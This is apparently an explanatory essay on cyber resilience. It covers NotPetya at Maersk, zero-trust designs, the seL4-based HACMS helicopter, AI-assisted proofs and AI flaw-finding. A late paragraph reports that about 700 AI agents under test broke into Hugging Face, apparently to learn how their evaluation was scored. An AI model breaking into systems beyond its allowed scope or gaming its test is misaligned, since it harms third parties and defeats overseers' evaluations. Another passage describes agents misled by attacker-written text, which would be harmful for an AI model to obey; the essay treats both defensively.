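About 80 percent of Ukrainian businesses used a tax program named M.E.Doc. *NotPetya*, a Columbia University case study by Steinberg, Stepan and Neary (2021), describes how attackers believed to work for Russian military intelligence reportedly stole an employee's password at the program's maker, exploited a server that nobody had updated in four years, and added backdoors to the program's updates. On June 27, 2017, they released malware that scrambled the contents of every computer it reached. Although the malware displayed a ransom demand, its purpose was destruction.

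The Danish company Maersk, which operated almost a fifth of the world's shipping capacity, had M.E.Doc on a computer in Odessa. NotPetya spread from there using two tools, EternalBlue and Mimikatz. EternalBlue exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files. The NSA had kept this flaw secret for five years, until a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked the exploit in April 2017. Microsoft had patched newer versions of Windows shortly before the leak. Mimikatz, which a French programmer wrote in 2011, extracts passwords from a computer's memory.

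EternalBlue and Mimikatz were more dangerous together than either was alone. EternalBlue could take over one unpatched computer, Mimikatz could find an administrator's password there, and that password gave access to patched computers too. The WannaCry malware had used EternalBlue a few weeks before NotPetya. Adam Banks, Maersk's technology chief, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec19 Interview* (2019) that the protections against WannaCry did not work against NotPetya.

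Both tools were public by June 2017, and the flaws they used were largely known. NotPetya is therefore evidence about limiting and recovering from damage, not about defending against an unforeseen class of attack.

Maersk had done little to limit the damage. Its network was flat, so a computer in one office could connect to computers almost anywhere else in the company. Maersk's technology staff had warned about this and had a redesign planned and budgeted. Nobody carried it out, because the work did not count toward the targets that determined technology executives' pay.

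The malware crippled offices and ports within minutes. Seventeen of Maersk's 76 port terminals stopped, and customers could no longer book shipments online. Banks recalled in Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025) that eight of 3,492 computers in Copenhagen still worked. Disconnecting the global network took about two hours according to Steinberg and colleagues, and six to eight according to Banks. By either account, the malware did most of its damage before the staff could respond.

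### One surviving copy

Maersk had backups of most of its servers, but not of its *domain controllers*. These were about 150 machines that held the directory of users and computers and determined what each user could access. Each controller kept a synchronized copy of the directory and could restore the others. This protected against a broken disk or a fire in one office. But the controllers ran the same system on the same network, and NotPetya wiped all it could reach, so having 150 copies gave little more protection than having one.

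Only one controller survived, because a power cut had taken it offline. Steinberg and colleagues place it in Ghana and say an employee carried the drive to Nigeria and handed it to a colleague. Banks places it in Lagos, and so does Powell, who later became Maersk's security chief, in Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US Firms*. The power cut happened to give the controller the protection that a separated network or an offline backup would have provided.

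Banks estimates that this copy saved up to four weeks. Restoring the directory still took nine days, which Powell considered too long. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said in ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack* that the company reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in about ten days, a job he thought would normally take six months. Recovery continued after that. Deloitte, which helped with the work, says in *Delivering sustainable transformation* that rebuilding all of the company's technology took five weeks. Steinberg and colleagues put full recovery at nearly two months, and Banks at three months.

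According to CIO Dive, Snabe said Maersk carried only about 20 percent less cargo than usual during the ten days of reinstallation. Employees kept records on paper and took orders through WhatsApp and their private Gmail accounts. Maersk's Linux machines, mainframes and central storage were unaffected because NotPetya attacked only Windows. The company had not planned the workarounds or the non-Windows systems as a defense, but both helped because they had little in common with the systems that failed.

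Maersk also had plenty of outside help. According to Banks, Deloitte and IBM supplied 10,000 extra people. Their networks and Microsoft's carried clean copies of the new software to local offices, where staff put it on USB sticks. A society whose suppliers had all failed at once would have no comparable help.

Estimates of the cost vary and do not all measure the same thing. In 2017, Maersk reported a financial impact of $250 million to $300 million. In 2019, Banks put lost revenue at $350 million (Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk's tech chief* (2019)), and in 2025 put the cost of the attack and recovery at $700 million, excluding lost revenue. A White House assessment put the damage to all victims at $10 billion.

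Powell concluded that companies need backups with no connection to the network, and need to test that they work. Criminals have also learned how much backups matter. According to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of investigations by Google's security company Mandiant, in 2025 ransomware groups deliberately attacked backups, login systems and the software that manages virtual machines.

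An offline backup works best against an attack that does its damage quickly, because any backup made beforehand is clean. If an intruder has been inside for nine months, as in some of the SolarWinds cases, recent backups may contain the backdoor. The owner then has to reinstall the programs from a trusted source and restore only the data.

### BeyondCorp and the NIST designs

Years earlier, Google had rebuilt its network on the assumption that an intruder might already be inside. In January 2010 the company disclosed that attackers in China had broken in and stolen intellectual property. They had used a flaw in Internet Explorer that Microsoft did not yet know about. The campaign, which also hit many other companies, became known as Operation Aurora. At the time, Google's internal network still trusted the computers inside its perimeter.

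Google responded with BeyondCorp, which ended this trust. Each work computer carries a certificate that identifies it, and a central inventory records whether its software is up to date. When an employee opens an internal application, the request goes to a gateway that checks the person, the computer and the rules for that application. The gateway treats a laptop in the office the same as one in a café. An intruder who takes over a computer can still do whatever its owner is allowed to do from it, but being on the office network gives no further access.

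Rose and colleagues generalized this approach in the 2020 NIST publication on zero trust, SP 800-207. In their design, a policy engine decides whether to allow a request, a policy administrator opens or closes the connection, and an enforcement point in front of the data carries out the decision. Permission for one resource does not extend to another. Under such rules, an Orion server could contact the devices it manages and little else.

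NIST published the document in August 2020, while the SolarWinds intruders were at work, so the intrusion confirmed the doctrine but did not inspire it. It also exposed a weak point. The signing key is part of the trusted base, and in these intrusions a policy engine would have received a correctly signed token. A zero-trust system can still detect that the supposed employee is using an unfamiliar computer or asking for unusual files, but only if it checks these separately from the token.

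Another NIST publication, SP 800-160 volume 2 (first issued in 2019 and revised in 2021), covers systems that must keep doing their essential work when such checks fail and an adversary controls part of them. Its four goals are to anticipate an attack, withstand it, recover from it and adapt afterwards. Several of the 14 techniques it offers for reaching them apply directly to Maersk, whose domain controllers had *redundancy* (spare copies) but lacked *diversity* (differences between the copies, so that one attack does not destroy them all) and *segmentation* (barriers between the copies).

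Other techniques are meant for an intruder nobody has noticed. *Non-persistence* means regularly replacing running software with a fresh copy from a protected source, which removes a backdoor even if nobody knew it was there. This would have failed against SUNBURST, because SolarWinds' own copy contained the backdoor. *Substantiated integrity* means checking that critical software and data are unaltered, as SolarWinds now does by comparing three builds. Barriers may also have flaws, so some engineers have used computers to prove that their software keeps its parts separate.

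### How long intruders stay

The usual measure of detection is *dwell time*, the number of days between an intruder's entry and its discovery. The median in Mandiant's investigations rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025. For espionage it was 122 days. Some intruders who used BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that runs on network equipment, stayed for nearly 400 days. Many organizations delete their logs after 90 days, so by the time they discover such an intruder, they can no longer find out how it got in.

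Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise in the median largely to these long stays, often on routers and similar devices that ordinary security software does not monitor. But victims first found evidence of an intrusion themselves, rather than hearing about it from someone else, in 52 percent of cases, up from 43 percent in 2024.

These figures cover only intrusions that somebody discovered and Mandiant investigated, so the true times are probably longer. The overall median also mixes ransomware with espionage. Ransomware groups announce themselves when they demand money, which shortens the dwell time even if the victim's monitoring detected nothing. The espionage figure better reflects how well organizations detect an intruder who wants to stay hidden.

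Faster detection may still come too late. Criminals who break into networks often hand them over to another group, which then does the damage. Kutscher reports that the median time before this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. No human team can respond that fast, so, as at Maersk, the barriers and offline copies have to be in place before the break-in.

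### Evidence that the designs work

The damage these designs prevent is hard to measure. The clearest result from SolarWinds is that the firewalls CISA described stopped the malware, but CISA did not say how many networks had them. Fewer than 1 percent of affected customers suffered further exploitation, so most networks without such a firewall escaped it too. The case for the rule depends mainly on how SUNBURST worked, since the intruders could not send it instructions without an outside connection.

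Microsoft went further in testimony that SecureWorld quotes, saying that most of the affected agencies it had examined lacked multi-factor login, least privilege and the other parts of zero trust. It argued that with these in place, the attacker would have had "only limited success" in reaching valuable data. This is plausible, but Microsoft sells such protections, and blaming the agencies' habits also drew attention away from the Windows weaknesses that CrowdStrike had criticized. Multi-factor login alone would not have been enough, because the intruders had found ways around it.

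A better test would compare many similar organizations with and without these designs. In 2021 CISA could not have done this even for the agencies it helps protect, because it did not know how many had divided their networks.

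## The DARPA helicopter test: separation proved by machine and attacked from inside

Comparing one machine before and after a redesign is easier than comparing hundreds of office networks. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, paid for such a comparison in its HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) program. Engineers rebuilt the software of a hobby quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter, using compartments enforced by a kernel with machine-checked proofs. A "red team" of professional attackers tried to break into both aircraft at the start and after each phase. Computerworld's *Secure UAVs step closer following NICTA tests* puts the project's cost at $18 million over four and a half years.

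### The aircraft and its compartments

The Little Bird is a 32-foot helicopter that can fly itself, though it carries a safety pilot in tests. One computer flies it, and a second, the mission computer, communicates with the ground station and runs extras such as the camera. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, Boeing's engineers were confident that nobody could hack the original version. The red team got in within an hour, through configuration and memory problems in other companies' components (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, 2018). The mission software was a single program running on Linux, and from there the attackers easily reached the flight computer, where they could have crashed the helicopter or flown it anywhere.

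*Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by members of the seL4 kernel team, compares the repair to strengthening an old building against earthquakes. The engineers first put the whole mission program, including its Linux system, into a virtual machine on top of seL4, which has about 10,000 lines of code. This step alone added no security. They then split the program into compartments with narrow channels between them. They rewrote the most important compartments, including the code that decrypts and checks commands, in Ivory, a language that prevents common memory errors.

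The camera software stayed on ordinary Linux in its own virtual machine. The designers expected it to have vulnerabilities and did not try to remove them. The software could send data to the mission manager, which checked it, but could not access any other compartment's memory.

### Six weeks outside, then a start inside

The red team had all the design documents, source code and finished programs, so the defense did not depend on secrecy. DARPA gave the team six weeks to break into the rebuilt helicopter, and the team failed. It then received administrator rights on the camera's Linux system, to simulate a successful attack there, and still could not get out of that system's compartment. In February 2017 the team tried again during a flight near Mesa, Arizona, with people on board.

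Cofer and colleagues describe two attacks from the flight tests. In one, a virus on a device in the USB socket that normally held the flight-data drive tried to spread from the data-logging software to the rest of the mission computer and disable the camera. In the other, altered camera software tried to reroute the helicopter into simulated forbidden airspace. The rebuilt software stopped both attacks. The red team's final report recorded no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or breaches of isolation in the verified components. In August 2021, DARPA let visitors to the hacker conference DEF CON attack the quadcopter, and they failed too, according to Gernot Heiser (2021), who led the kernel's research group.

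The red team had easily broken the original helicopter, so it did not later fail for lack of skill. But it had only six weeks, and an attacker with more time or better ideas might have found something. That happened with Rowhammer, where researchers found bit flips on memory modules that had resisted an earlier attack. Confidence in the helicopter's compartments therefore has to come mainly from the proofs, while the attacks served to reveal assumptions the designers had missed.

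The designers also excluded some threats from the start. An attacker can always jam the radio link. Someone who steals an operator's identity can order the helicopter to crash, because the designers decided that a military drone must obey any command from an authorized user. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) points out that the protocols between drones and ground stations still do not account for misuse by an adversary or an unskilled pilot.

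The channels between compartments carry a similar risk. Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) explains that the camera can lock onto a spot on the ground and calculate its position, and the helicopter then circles that spot. A hijacked camera could send a false position through its permitted channel. Isolation would not prevent this, so safety would depend on the mission manager's checks.

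The flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system without such proofs. The team accepted this because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world. The team drew its security requirements partly from public catalogs of known attacks and weaknesses, so it could have missed a kind of harm they did not list, even if the compartments worked perfectly.

### What the proof rules out

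Testing checks only the inputs somebody tries. To cover every input, seL4's developers wrote a *specification*, an exact description of what the kernel may do in response to each request. They then proved that the kernel's code never does anything else. Isabelle, a program for checking proofs, verified every step. Further proofs show that a kernel following the specification keeps compartments apart.

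A compartment can act on something outside itself only if it holds a *capability*, a token that identifies an object and its permitted uses. The designers describe the permissions in a policy. The *authority confinement* theorem guarantees that no compartment ever gains more authority than the policy allows.

Another theorem, *integrity*, limits what a compartment can change. Suppose the policy lets the camera's compartment only send messages to the mission manager. Then the camera's software can change the manager's message buffer and the record of whether the manager is running or waiting, but no other data outside its own compartment. This holds for every program the compartment could run, including programs nobody has written yet.

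The *confidentiality* theorem concerns reading. If the machine is started twice with different secrets in the other compartments, the camera's software must read the same data both times, apart from whatever the policy lets those compartments send it.

None of these theorems contains a list of attacks. If the kernel had a flaw that let the camera overwrite a flight command, *s*′(*d*) would differ from *s*(*d*) for that command and the proof would have failed, whether or not anyone had ever described that kind of flaw. Proof is therefore a stronger defense against unforeseen software flaws than any filter or patch, as long as the flaws work through something the mathematical model includes.

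DARPA writes that the attackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in the camera's compartment, a stronger claim than the kernel team's article makes. In 2018 the complete set of proofs applied only to seL4 on ARMv7 processors. The version with hardware support for virtual machines had a proof of correct behavior but not yet proofs of the security theorems. The step from the kernel's theorems to the safety of the whole aircraft was still an informal argument.

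### What the proofs take for granted

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what has to be true for the theorems to apply to a real machine. About 340 lines of low-level assembly code and 1,200 lines of startup code must be correct, although the proofs don't cover them. Devices that write directly to memory must not overwrite the kernel. The processor and memory must behave as the model predicts. All of this belongs to the trusted base, as does the program that checks the proof. For some processors, the developers have also verified the compiled kernel, so they no longer need to trust the compiler.

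Rowhammer violates the assumption about memory. If a program uses it to flip a bit in another compartment, *s*′(*d*) differs from *s*(*d*) even though the kernel followed its specification. seL4's security policy gives incorruptible memory as an example of an assumption that may be impossible to fix, because it is "quite fundamental to the proofs".

The confidentiality theorem also doesn't cover leaks like those in Spectre, because its model doesn't include how long anything takes. According to slides from NICTA (2013), the Australian institute where the team worked, the theorem covered only systems in which devices could not write directly to memory or interrupt the processor, and in which the channels between compartments stayed fixed.

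For the helicopter, integrity mattered more than confidentiality, but integrity depended on keeping some data secret. The mission computer held the keys that authenticated commands. If the camera's software had learned a key through a timing leak, an attacker could have used it to forge commands that the helicopter would accept.

### Adding time and bit flips to the model

Researchers are trying to extend the proofs to cover timing leaks. *Time protection* is a set of mechanisms that make seL4 divide shared hardware between compartments or clear it when switching between them, and wait so that every switch takes the same time. Sison (2026) reports that the waiting worked well in tests, but that the x86 and ARM processors examined in an earlier study had no command to clear some of their internal records, so software could not close some timing leaks.

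Proving that time protection works is also harder than proving that the kernel gives correct results, because two programs can produce the same result while touching different parts of memory, and an attacker may detect the difference by timing. *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection* (Liang, 2025) addresses one part of this problem. The existing proof links an intermediate version of seL4, written in Haskell, to the final C code, but showing that the Haskell version stays within its share of memory does not by itself show that the C version does.

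In *Mechanised operational semantics of Rowhammer*, Berger and Naseredini add bit flips to a model of a simple programming language. Reading a location in an ordinary model returns a value and leaves memory unchanged, but in theirs it returns a probability distribution over pairs of a value and a possibly altered memory. They then prove that a known defense works. If every protected row is far enough from every other row used by the program or an attacker, the program behaves exactly as it would without Rowhammer, however likely the flips are.

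"Far enough" is a physical quantity that somebody has to measure. If flips reach farther than expected, as they did in 2022, the theorem remains true but no longer describes the chip. Both projects also began after other people had discovered the relevant effect. Proofs can exclude software flaws that nobody has imagined, but the model cannot include a physical effect that nobody knows about unless a broader assumption happens to cover it.

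### Cheaper proofs

Verifying seL4 took 20 person-years, and moving the proofs to new processors takes years more. Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on the kernel, completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit ARM processors in August 2026, two years after the proof of correct behavior. With so much work required, few owners could verify more than a small part of their software.

AI sharply reduced the effort that formal verification takes. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), from Anthropic and its partner Theorem, describes how Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The work started from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude proved that 239 of these tests cannot crash on any input, and a small checking program verified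 the proofs.

The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs cover every input under 64 megabytes. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, too many to test one by one. The Russian technology site OpenNET reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines and that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed (*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, 2026).

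Comparing weeks with 20 person-years exaggerates the change, because the two projects proved different things. A library that never crashes can still give wrong answers or reveal a secret, whereas seL4's proofs cover everything the kernel does within the model. The library proofs also assume a single-threaded program on a modeled RISC-V processor, which is simpler than the x86 chips in most servers. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof covering a complete x86 program running on Linux.

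Google DeepMind's system AlphaProof Code proved more ambitious properties of existing software. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) applied it to the code that implements the messaging app Signal's encryption protocol and proved, among other properties, that someone who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages. The AI's 6.5 million lines of proof rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust. Like other proofs about encryption, these assume the underlying cryptography is strong, and the discoveries announced in December 2026 show that such an assumption can fail.

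### Choosing what to prove

Stating the right property matters more when proofs are easy to produce. Tolmach and Klaus argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as AI takes over proof writing, the specification and the model become the bottleneck. Their employer sells verification, but examples support their argument. In October 2025 Succinct Labs announced a project to verify the core components of its virtual processor. Cody Gunton later described how reviewers found gaps, some previously unknown, outside what the proofs had established.

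Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod blame much of computing's insecurity on specifications written in ordinary prose in *Escaping the Quicksand*, a draft from July 2026. Prose is ambiguous, and a computer cannot test a program against it. For example, one part of the widely used compiler GCC treats a memory address as carrying information about where it came from, while another treats it as a plain number. The two choices permit incompatible optimizations. They propose specifications that a computer can run to decide whether a program's behavior is allowed. Engineers could use these for better tests immediately and for proofs later.

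Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod doubt that AI bug-finding will end the contest between attackers and defenders, because it helps attackers at least as much. They estimate that writing the missing specifications of processors, languages and operating systems would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. No single company has much reason to pay for them, since its competitors would benefit equally.

For some systems, however, nobody knows how to write the specification. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection about AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other software. If a user asks an agent to comment on a bug report, the agent needs permission to write in one comment box. If the user then asks for a summary, it needs different permissions. The right policy changes with each request, and the agent has to infer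 it from ordinary language while reading text that an attacker may have written. If the AI model itself enforces the policy and is right 99 percent of the time, an attacker can look for the 1 percent of cases it gets wrong. Christodorescu and colleagues think provable defenses built on such a model may be impossible.

Engineers can instead treat the model as HACMS treated the camera, and apply their guarantees to the compartment around it. One such system, ceLLMate, lets an agent click and type freely in a browser but checks the resulting messages to websites against a policy. Such a check can stop the agent from contacting a forbidden site or deleting a file. But if the policy permits comments, the check cannot reliably distinguish helpful comments from harmful ones, just as the compartment around the camera could not distinguish true positions from false ones.

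## AI systems as finders of unknown flaws

The red team that attacked DARPA's helicopter had six weeks, but an AI system can search code for as long as somebody pays for the computing. In 2026 Google and Anthropic used AI to search some of the most widely used software and found old flaws faster than people could repair them.

### How long flaws stayed secret before AI

The most detailed figures from the years before AI come from a private group that looked for zero-days and wrote exploits for them. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, obtained the group's records of more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) calculated that flaws became publicly known an average of 6.9 years after the group found them. A quarter of the flaws stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. Writing a working exploit took a median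 of 22 days, so the group could use most of its exploits for years. Neither the type of mistake nor the affected system reliably predicted how long a flaw would stay secret, though the sample may have been too small to show a difference.

In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 percent of the flaws in the group's stock. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) reported a higher rate. It covered more than 2,600 flaws, most of them serious, in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone operating system Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. At least two parties had independently reported 12.7 percent of them. The rate was 10.8 percent for Chrome and 21.9 percent for Android. Herr and Schneier (2017) had estimated 15 to 20 percent a few months earlier in *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities*, but lowered the figure after discovering that some duplicates in Chrome's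 records came from the same person or from Google's own automatic tests.

The two studies measured different things. Ablon and Bogart started with flaws that a secretive group had found and checked how many became public. They suspected that such groups look for different flaws than public researchers do, and use different methods. Herr and colleagues started with flaws that somebody had reported to the software's maker, and counted how many a second party also reported before the flaw became public. People who report flaws in Chrome often run similar tools on the same code, so they tend to find the same flaws. The overlap also depends on the length of the period, and it rose from 5.7 to 40 percent when Ablon and Bogart treated all 14 years as a single interval.

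In a simple model, the better two teams are at finding flaws in a program, the more their findings overlap. Suppose the program contains *N* flaws, and the teams independently find *a* and *b* of them at random. They can expect to have *ab*/*N* flaws in common, so the second team finds a share *b*/*N* of what the first team found. With 1,000 flaws, that share is 6 percent if each team finds 60, and 50 percent if better tools let each find 500. Some flaws are easier to find than others, which makes the real overlap larger.

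AI should therefore make rediscovery more common, especially if attackers and defenders use similar models. A spy agency's secret exploits would then lose their value sooner, but a company that finds a flaw in its own product would have less time to fix it before someone else finds it.

### A flaw from 2008 in server firmware

A case from 2026 fits this prediction. Most hardware makers build their firmware, the software that runs first when a computer is switched on, from open-source code called EDK II. EDK II includes a driver that lets a machine load its operating system over a network, which companies use to set up servers in bulk. The driver copied incoming error messages into a space of 504 bytes, and mistakes from April 2008 let longer messages run past the end and overwrite the firmware's memory.

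The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) explains that an attacker who could reach the machine during startup could always crash it. An attacker who also knew the exact firmware version could run code before the operating system loaded. Google's researchers used this to get past Secure Boot, which is supposed to let only signed operating systems start. Secure Boot relies on the firmware, part of the trusted base, and their attack changed the firmware's own signature checks. Competing manufacturers build on the same code, so the flaw was also a common-cause failure that buying servers from several makers would not necessarily have prevented.

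Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* that programmers had revised the faulty code four times, auditors had reviewed it and fuzzing projects had tested it. Even so, the flaw's age partly reflects neglect. The networking package that contained it had lacked a designated maintainer since mid-2023, and the security company Quarkslab had already found nine other flaws there. The 18 years also can't be compared directly with RAND's 6.9, because RAND counted from the day somebody found a flaw, not the day a programmer introduced it.

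Google found the flaw in May with a system built on its Gemini models, which checked and filtered possible flaws before an engineer saw them. An unreleased Anthropic model found it in early September by reading the code, without using crash reports. At RAND's yearly rate, outsiders would have had only about a 2 percent chance of finding a particular flaw within four months. One coincidence is not enough to establish a new rate, particularly since people publicize coincidences. Faisal reports that Anthropic nevertheless took it as a warning that others with similar tools could have found the flaw too.

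The Anthropic model also wrote a fix, tests for it and rules for detecting attacks. EDK II's maintainers refined the fix and added it to their code on October 15, about five months after Google's discovery. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warned that the fix could take months more to reach machines in use. Each manufacturer has to build and test its own version, and owners then have to restart servers they want to keep running.

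### More flaws than people can repair

As recently as 2025, AI mainly helped human researchers work faster. Microsoft used its Security Copilot to look for flaws in bootloaders, the programs that start an operating system, and estimated that this saved its team about a week. By contrast, Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos Preview model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. Many of the flaws were ten or twenty years old, and the oldest that Anthropic reported at the time was a 27-year-old mistake in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for their attention to security.

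The OpenBSD search took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings, according to Anthropic's account in PC Gamer. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. Automated tests had hit the faulty code five million times without catching the problem, according to an Anthropic statement quoted by Tom's Hardware. A fuzz test can run a faulty line many times and still miss the mistake if only a rare combination of values triggers it, whereas a model can work out those values by reading the code.

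By mid-November, researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities in 2026, over twice the total for 2025. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* reports that Microsoft fixed that many in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, and that it also attributed the volume to language models.

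VulnCheck also found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4 percent. When the number of flaws doubles, a steady share still means about twice as many exploited flaws. However, nobody has seen an attack on most of the newly discovered flaws, and many would never have been worth an attacker's time. The share can also rise later, since attackers may start to use a flaw long after it is recorded.

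Anthropic publishes a running count of what its models have found in open-source software. On November 2, 2026, it stood as follows:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Repaired by the maintainers | 629 |

The outside firms confirmed 94 percent of the candidates they reviewed, so most of the models' findings are probably real. But they had reviewed only about a sixth of the list, and Anthropic says human review limits the pace. The company sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without that review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them.

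Maintainers had repaired about 12 percent of the flaws reported to them. In a critical review, VulnCheck counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. The share repaired should grow, since some of the reports were only days old, but a repair protects only the people who install it.

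An attacker has no such backlog. Someone who wants to enter one network needs only a single flaw that works there, while defenders have to confirm and repair every flaw that matters and then distribute the patches. In the long run defenders may still gain more, because a repaired flaw is gone for every attacker and old code contains a limited number of flaws. But programmers keep adding new code, and attackers can study each published patch to learn where the flaw is on machines whose owners haven't installed it. In 2017 Ablon and Bogart advised defenders to assume that intruders would get in and to design systems that contain the damage. That advice is more urgent when defenders have a long list of known but unrepaired flaws.

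### New classes or more of the old ones

The flaws AI has found are new to the people responsible for the software, but nearly all the published ones work in familiar ways. Anthropic's page lists 95 public CVE records with a label for the type of mistake. About two thirds concern programs that read or write outside the memory set aside for some data, or that use memory after releasing it. Most of the others are also textbook mistakes, such as missing permission checks. Three are SQL injections, like the one in the online shop. One record is labelled "other", but it describes a stack buffer overflow, which attackers were already exploiting in the 1980s. The EDK II flaw is also a buffer overflow.

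Human attackers have mostly relied on familiar methods too. *Zero Day Attacks* (2026), a study of 937 zero-day records, concludes that such attacks succeed because the flaw is undisclosed, not because attackers behave in new ways. But two of its three data sources contain only software flaws, so they could not have shown a hardware surprise like Rowhammer.

The labels are weaker evidence about what AI could find. A search needs some way to recognize success. This is easy for memory errors, because a standard tool stops the program and reports the error as soon as it happens. The titles of several entries on Anthropic's page read like such a tool's crash report. No tool reports that a program has violated an assumption nobody wrote down. The models may therefore have found so many familiar flaws partly because people set up the search to count familiar flaws as success. A new class of flaw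 might also go unrecognized at first.

Familiar flaws can produce an unfamiliar attack when someone combines them. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five attacks that an unreleased model developed. One ran the attacker's code through Chrome after a single click, another did so on Linux without any action by the user, and a third got past Android's lock screen. Modern browsers put web pages in compartments, so an attacker usually has to chain several flaws to get from a page to the rest of the computer, which takes people a lot of skill and time. If AI lets attackers chain flaws with little of either, a barrier that has flaws of its own will delay them less, even if every flaw belongs to a class that engineers have known for decades.

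The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026 are the best candidates for a truly new discovery by AI, but as long as the methods stay secret, outsiders can't tell whether they rest on a new kind of attack or a clever use of a known one. The hardware surprises described earlier aren't evidence that AI finds new kinds of flaws, since published accounts credit the new forms of Spectre in 2026 to university researchers. The evidence so far suggests that AI has mainly found more flaws of known kinds, much faster and in places where people had stopped looking.

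The source of an attack can be a surprise even when its methods are not. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents had taken part, apparently to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". Few threat models would have included an intruder from another company's safety test.

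### Removing a whole class at once

If most of the flaws belong to known classes, engineers don't have to find them one at a time. A *class-level fix* changes the tools or the design so that programmers can no longer make a certain mistake, or so that the mistake does little harm. If the online shop's programmers always call the database in the way that keeps commands separate from typed text, they close every SQL injection hole, including those nobody had noticed.

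The fix for memory errors is a *memory-safe language*. EDK II is written in C, where a program that copies 600 bytes into a space for 504 overwrites whatever comes next. In Rust, a newer language, the program checks the length and stops if the data doesn't fit. Rust's compiler also tracks which part of a program owns each piece of data, and rejects programs that might use the data after its owner has released it. With these checks, the long message used to attack EDK II might still have prevented a server from starting, but it could not have overwritten the firmware.

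Google has tried this on Android, where memory errors made up 76 percent of vulnerabilities in 2019. It left most of the old C and C++ code alone and wrote more and more of the new code in memory-safe languages. Jeff Vander Stoep and Alex Rebert of Google reported in *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) that the share had fallen to 24 percent. The yearly number of memory flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so an increase in other kinds of flaw cannot fully explain the smaller share.

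In *Rust in Android* (2025), Vander Stoep put the share below 20 percent. Android then contained about five million lines of Rust, in which Google had found one potential memory flaw, before release. The flaw was in code marked "unsafe", where Rust lets programmers do things the compiler cannot check. Another layer of defense, a memory allocator that puts guard zones around large blocks of data, would have kept attackers from exploiting it. Vander Stoep compares this single flaw with about 1,000 per million lines in Android's older C and C++ code. People have had less time to search the newer Rust code, but that can hardly explain so large a difference.

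Google could leave the old code in place because flaws become rarer as code ages. Vander Stoep and Rebert estimated that five-year-old code has between 3.4 and 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code, since people gradually find and repair them. These estimates are based on the flaws people could find. The mistakes in EDK II and OpenBSD had survived for decades, and AI may find more flaws in other old code than its record suggests. Owners of such code would then have to rewrite the most exposed parts, put them in compartments or prove them safe, which AI has also made cheaper.

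A class-level fix can stop flaws that nobody has found, but someone must first describe the class, and the fix works only if the layers beneath it do. Spectre, for example, can bypass the bounds checks that Rust adds.

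## What the cases share and where they differ

Every defense in the six cases relied on something beneath it, and whether the defense worked depended largely on whether the attack hit what it relied on. The table compares the cases. Its last row uses the server firmware flaw as the example of what AI systems have found.

| Case | Time unnoticed | First finder | Assumption that failed | General defense that helped | What it missed | Time to repair |
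|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
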